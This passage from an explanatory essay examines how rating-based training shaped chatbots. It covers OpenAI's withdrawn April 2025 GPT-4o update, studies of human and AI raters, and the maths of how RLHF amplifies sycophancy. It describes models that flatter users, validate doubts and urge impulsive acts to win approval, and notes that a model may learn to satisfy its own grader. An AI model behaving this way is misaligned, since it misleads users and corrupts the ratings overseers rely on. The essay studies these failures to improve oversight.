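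Developers can reduce both problems by recording who saw each alert and what they did next. They shouldn't assume an alert was false just because the patient got early treatment and stayed well. A cleaner method is to run a new model silently, calculating scores that nobody sees. Wong and colleagues say that silent testing of both versions would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Silent testing is easiest before a hospital turns on its first sepsis alert, and the hospital can keep those records to test every later version.

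## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings, testers' warnings and model training

Hospitals have good reason not to train a model directly on clinicians' overrides, but chatbot developers routinely train on people's opinions of their models' answers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, partly by training it on users' ratings. The new version flattered people and encouraged harmful impulses. OpenAI withdrew it within days and later said that some of its testers had sensed a problem before the release.

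### How a rating changes a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains such a model. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Some signals concern whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the chatbot behaves.

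People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers often build a second model to predict their ratings. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The second model, called a reward model, learns a score r for each answer so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should be about 0.41 higher than B's. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

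Raters therefore have an unusual power for reviewers, because their ratings don't change the answer the original user sees but do affect what the chatbot later tells everyone else.

### What OpenAI changed, and what its tests found

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

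Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI thinks the data from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally does. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts reports a test that separates the effects of the changes, so the ratings data are a likely but unproven cause.

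Before the release, OpenAI had checked the model in several ways:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour.
- In small A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it.
- Safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
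- Experienced staff held conversations with the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't made their work part of the release process.

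OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' impressions, and it released the model because the users who tried it had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal data had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

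OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. A person may enjoy being told that a plan is brilliant and regret it a month later, but a thumbs-up rating records only the first reaction. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

### Why the testers' warning lost

The blogger Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agrees, calling the release "the wrong call" and saying it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

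The favourable numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people for approval would do well in such a test because of the flattery. The testers judged the model against OpenAI's principles, so their opinion was more independent of the training. Similarly, hotline staff in Allegheny County could correct the risk score because they had information that didn't share its faults.

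In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the testers had only limited epistemic access and little causal power. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. "Slightly off" is a vague reason to hold back a product that did well in other tests. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers had disliked earlier updates that turned out well, and an objection would mean little if they objected to every release.

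But before deciding whether to release or abandon the model, OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, written a few hundred similar prompts, and compared how the old and new versions responded. A prompt might describe a foolish plan, or state a false belief and ask for an opinion. This would have given OpenAI a measurement of the behavior that bothered the testers, probably after only a short delay. A company that requires numbers before it will act on a warning needs a quick way to produce them. Otherwise, it will not act on warnings about problems it has never measured.

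### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

Across the two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other evaluations;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase first;
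- give long-term satisfaction more weight in its use of feedback;
- offer several default personalities and explore "democratic" input into the standard one;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

There is good evidence that OpenAI now measures sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document published with its next major model in August 2025, reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version on prompts resembling real conversations, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

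OpenAI achieved this partly by scoring answers for sycophancy during training and using the score as a reward signal. This addresses the cause more directly than a system prompt does, but if the same kind of grader also produced the test results, the model may have learned to satisfy the grader. OpenAI doesn't state in the card whether it used the same kind of grader for both, and all the figures are its own.

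OpenAI has broadened its other tests too. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance. It reports that after work with more than 170 mental health experts, responses that fell short of what OpenAI wanted became 65% to 80% less common. In its 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content in traffic resembling that of real users. However, in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that card, Zvi saw no improvement on OpenAI's measures of how the model handles mental health and self-harm.

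OpenAI delivered the choice of personalities with GPT-5. *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (Çıtak, 2025) lists Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Choice may help people who dislike flattery, but it does less for those who enjoy flattery and are being harmed by it.

The promise to explain smaller updates has had at least some effect. OpenAI published a separate safety document, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, for a 2026 revision of a model already in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way.

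The promise about blocking releases matters most for the testers, but these documents can't show whether OpenAI has kept it, because a system card describes a model that the company decided to release. To know whether OpenAI now gives testers' objections more weight, outsiders would need a record of the objections to each model, including versions it held back, and of what the company did about them.

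### Google DeepMind's test of combined ratings

A developer can also try to improve the ratings before training a model on them. Chatbots' answers become harder to rate well as they get longer and more technical. When OpenAI had people check its automated fact-checker for GPT-5, they agreed with it on 75% of claims, and a closer look at the disagreements suggested that the software was catching more real errors than the people.

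In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people could still add something to a more accurate AI rater. People and an AI fact-checker judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini was accurate. The AI searched the web and ran 50 times on each sentence. The researchers took its most common verdict and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed.

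In the first round, 475 online workers rated the sentences without help. The researchers then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the human majority's verdict otherwise. They used the human verdict for 280 sentences. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%.

| Who rates the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy | Approximate errors |
|---|---|---|
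| One person, on average | 75.1% | 478 |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% | 372 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with people on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% | 205 |
| The same, with people shown evidence the AI found | 91.3% | 167 |

People improved the result even though they were less accurate than the AI overall, because the AI's confidence identified sentences they judged better than it did. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, allocated its second radiologist on a similar principle. The 89.3% may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. But a range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI alone.

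### Which help makes raters defer

The DeepMind researchers next divided workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), had warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it.

Showing people a list of search results with quotations from relevant web pages, but without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised their accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other kind of help raised it significantly. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people shown this list were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

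People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at about 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score didn't prevent this. Another group saw the AI argue for both "accurate" and "inaccurate", which neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

In a later round, after many of the workers had practised, evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Unassisted individuals reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and showing workers the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. The best figure in the table, 91.3%, comes from a round open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% comes from the first round, so some of the difference may be due to practice rather than evidence. Combined accuracy with practised, unassisted raters was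 90.3%.

A larger follow-up makes the general approach look less reliable. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, biased answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI on 65.3%. They often made different mistakes, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. But the methods the researchers tried were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using the better of the two.

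AI assistance also made raters less useful as a check. Of the questions the AI got wrong, the groups answered 36.7% correctly without help and 20.6% when they saw three possible answers from the AI. With a second method, in which the AI broke the task into parts and filled in many of them, the share fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Accuracy rose on questions the AI got right, which hid most of the loss in the overall averages. Raters also recognised fewer unsafe plans with help. They recognised 89.7% without it, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two methods.

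Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't show that assistance caused these differences. They also tested forms of help that showed raters answers, so their results don't contradict DeepMind's finding about evidence alone. The results are better evidence against assuming that a method of combining people and AI will transfer from one task to another.

### Research that strengthens belief in a wrong answer

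Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that having raters look for evidence themselves, as the DeepMind result might suggest, can fail when they already know the AI's answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, information that supports what one already believes. The researchers ran two studies with difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and the AI was right 75% of the time in both.

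In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with a chatbot and could then change their answers. Their final answers were 71% correct, significantly below the chatbot's 75%. Half of the participants had first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these didn't clearly raise their overall accuracy, but they did better than the other half on the questions the chatbot got wrong. That last result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

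In the second study, people had much more time: 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an AI answer, knowing that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate.

Those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%. They were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer, despite doing about 1,700 hours of research in total, assuming everyone spent the suggested 20 minutes. On average, they became more confident in the AI's answer after the research, even when the answer was wrong and even when each correct answer earned them a $15 bonus.

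Some increase in confidence was reasonable, because the AI was usually right. People also moved less towards its answer when that answer was wrong. But research that raises confidence in wrong answers isn't working as a check. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have counted support for any one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. For example, a medical answer can describe the anatomy correctly and still recommend the wrong operation.

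Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer and got 73% right. That group is too small to show much about accuracy, but the AI hadn't influenced their opinions. The models in these studies are old. Newer ones make fewer simple mistakes, but the mistakes they still make may be harder for a non-expert to find.

Raters have to see a chatbot's answer to judge it, so developers can't remove this influence completely. They can withhold a second AI's verdict on the answer, as the DeepMind experiment did. They can also have some raters research the question before reading the answer, though neither study tested that.

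### Why a shared error spreads

A radiologist who misreads a mammogram harms one patient, whereas a rater's isolated mistake may do no harm because thousands of other ratings outweigh it. This is why taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% in DeepMind's first round. But a vote doesn't remove a mistake that most raters make, and if more ratings are collected, the reward model only learns that mistake more precisely.

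People do seem to share a preference for agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing human ratings in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically what training does with such a preference. In an idealised version of training, the model's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to

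old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training pursues reward.

Suppose that when users state a false belief, the model agrees with them 30% of the time before training. Suppose also that all answers that agree earn one reward, and all answers that correct the user earn another. If 60% of raters prefer agreement, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by (0.6/0.4)^β.

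| Strength of training (β) | Model agrees, if 60% of raters prefer agreement | Model agrees, if 60% prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.7% |

Training turns a modest majority preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. In the last row, a chatbot would endorse the false belief 96% of the time even though 40% of raters wanted it to correct the user. By contrast, if 60% of raters truly preferred correction but a quarter of all ratings were made at random, correction would still win 57.5% of comparisons, and training would still push the model towards it.

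In real training, a developer normally has other reward signals, as OpenAI did, and these can outweigh a bias in the ratings. The effect is also small if the model hardly ever agrees with false beliefs to begin with. But Shapira and colleagues show that checking average rewards isn't always enough. Answers that correct the user can earn more on average while a few flattering ones earn extremely high rewards, and strong training will favour those few. In their experiments, such gaps in reward were common and changed models' behaviour in every setup they tried.

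Raters may also defer to AI. If they approve a model's wrong answer because an assistant recommended it, training rewards the model for the error they were supposed to catch. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% in Shi and colleagues' study would then mean more mistakes in the current ratings and fewer corrections for the next model to learn from.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, calculated to be just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. Model curators could also check raters for a bias toward agreement before training by including test cases in the comparisons they judge. Each test case would pair an answer that endorses a user's false belief with an equally polite one that corrects it. A thousand such comparisons would measure the share of raters who choose agreement to within about three percentage points. If more than half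 did, the curators would know that more ratings of the same kind would make the model worse.
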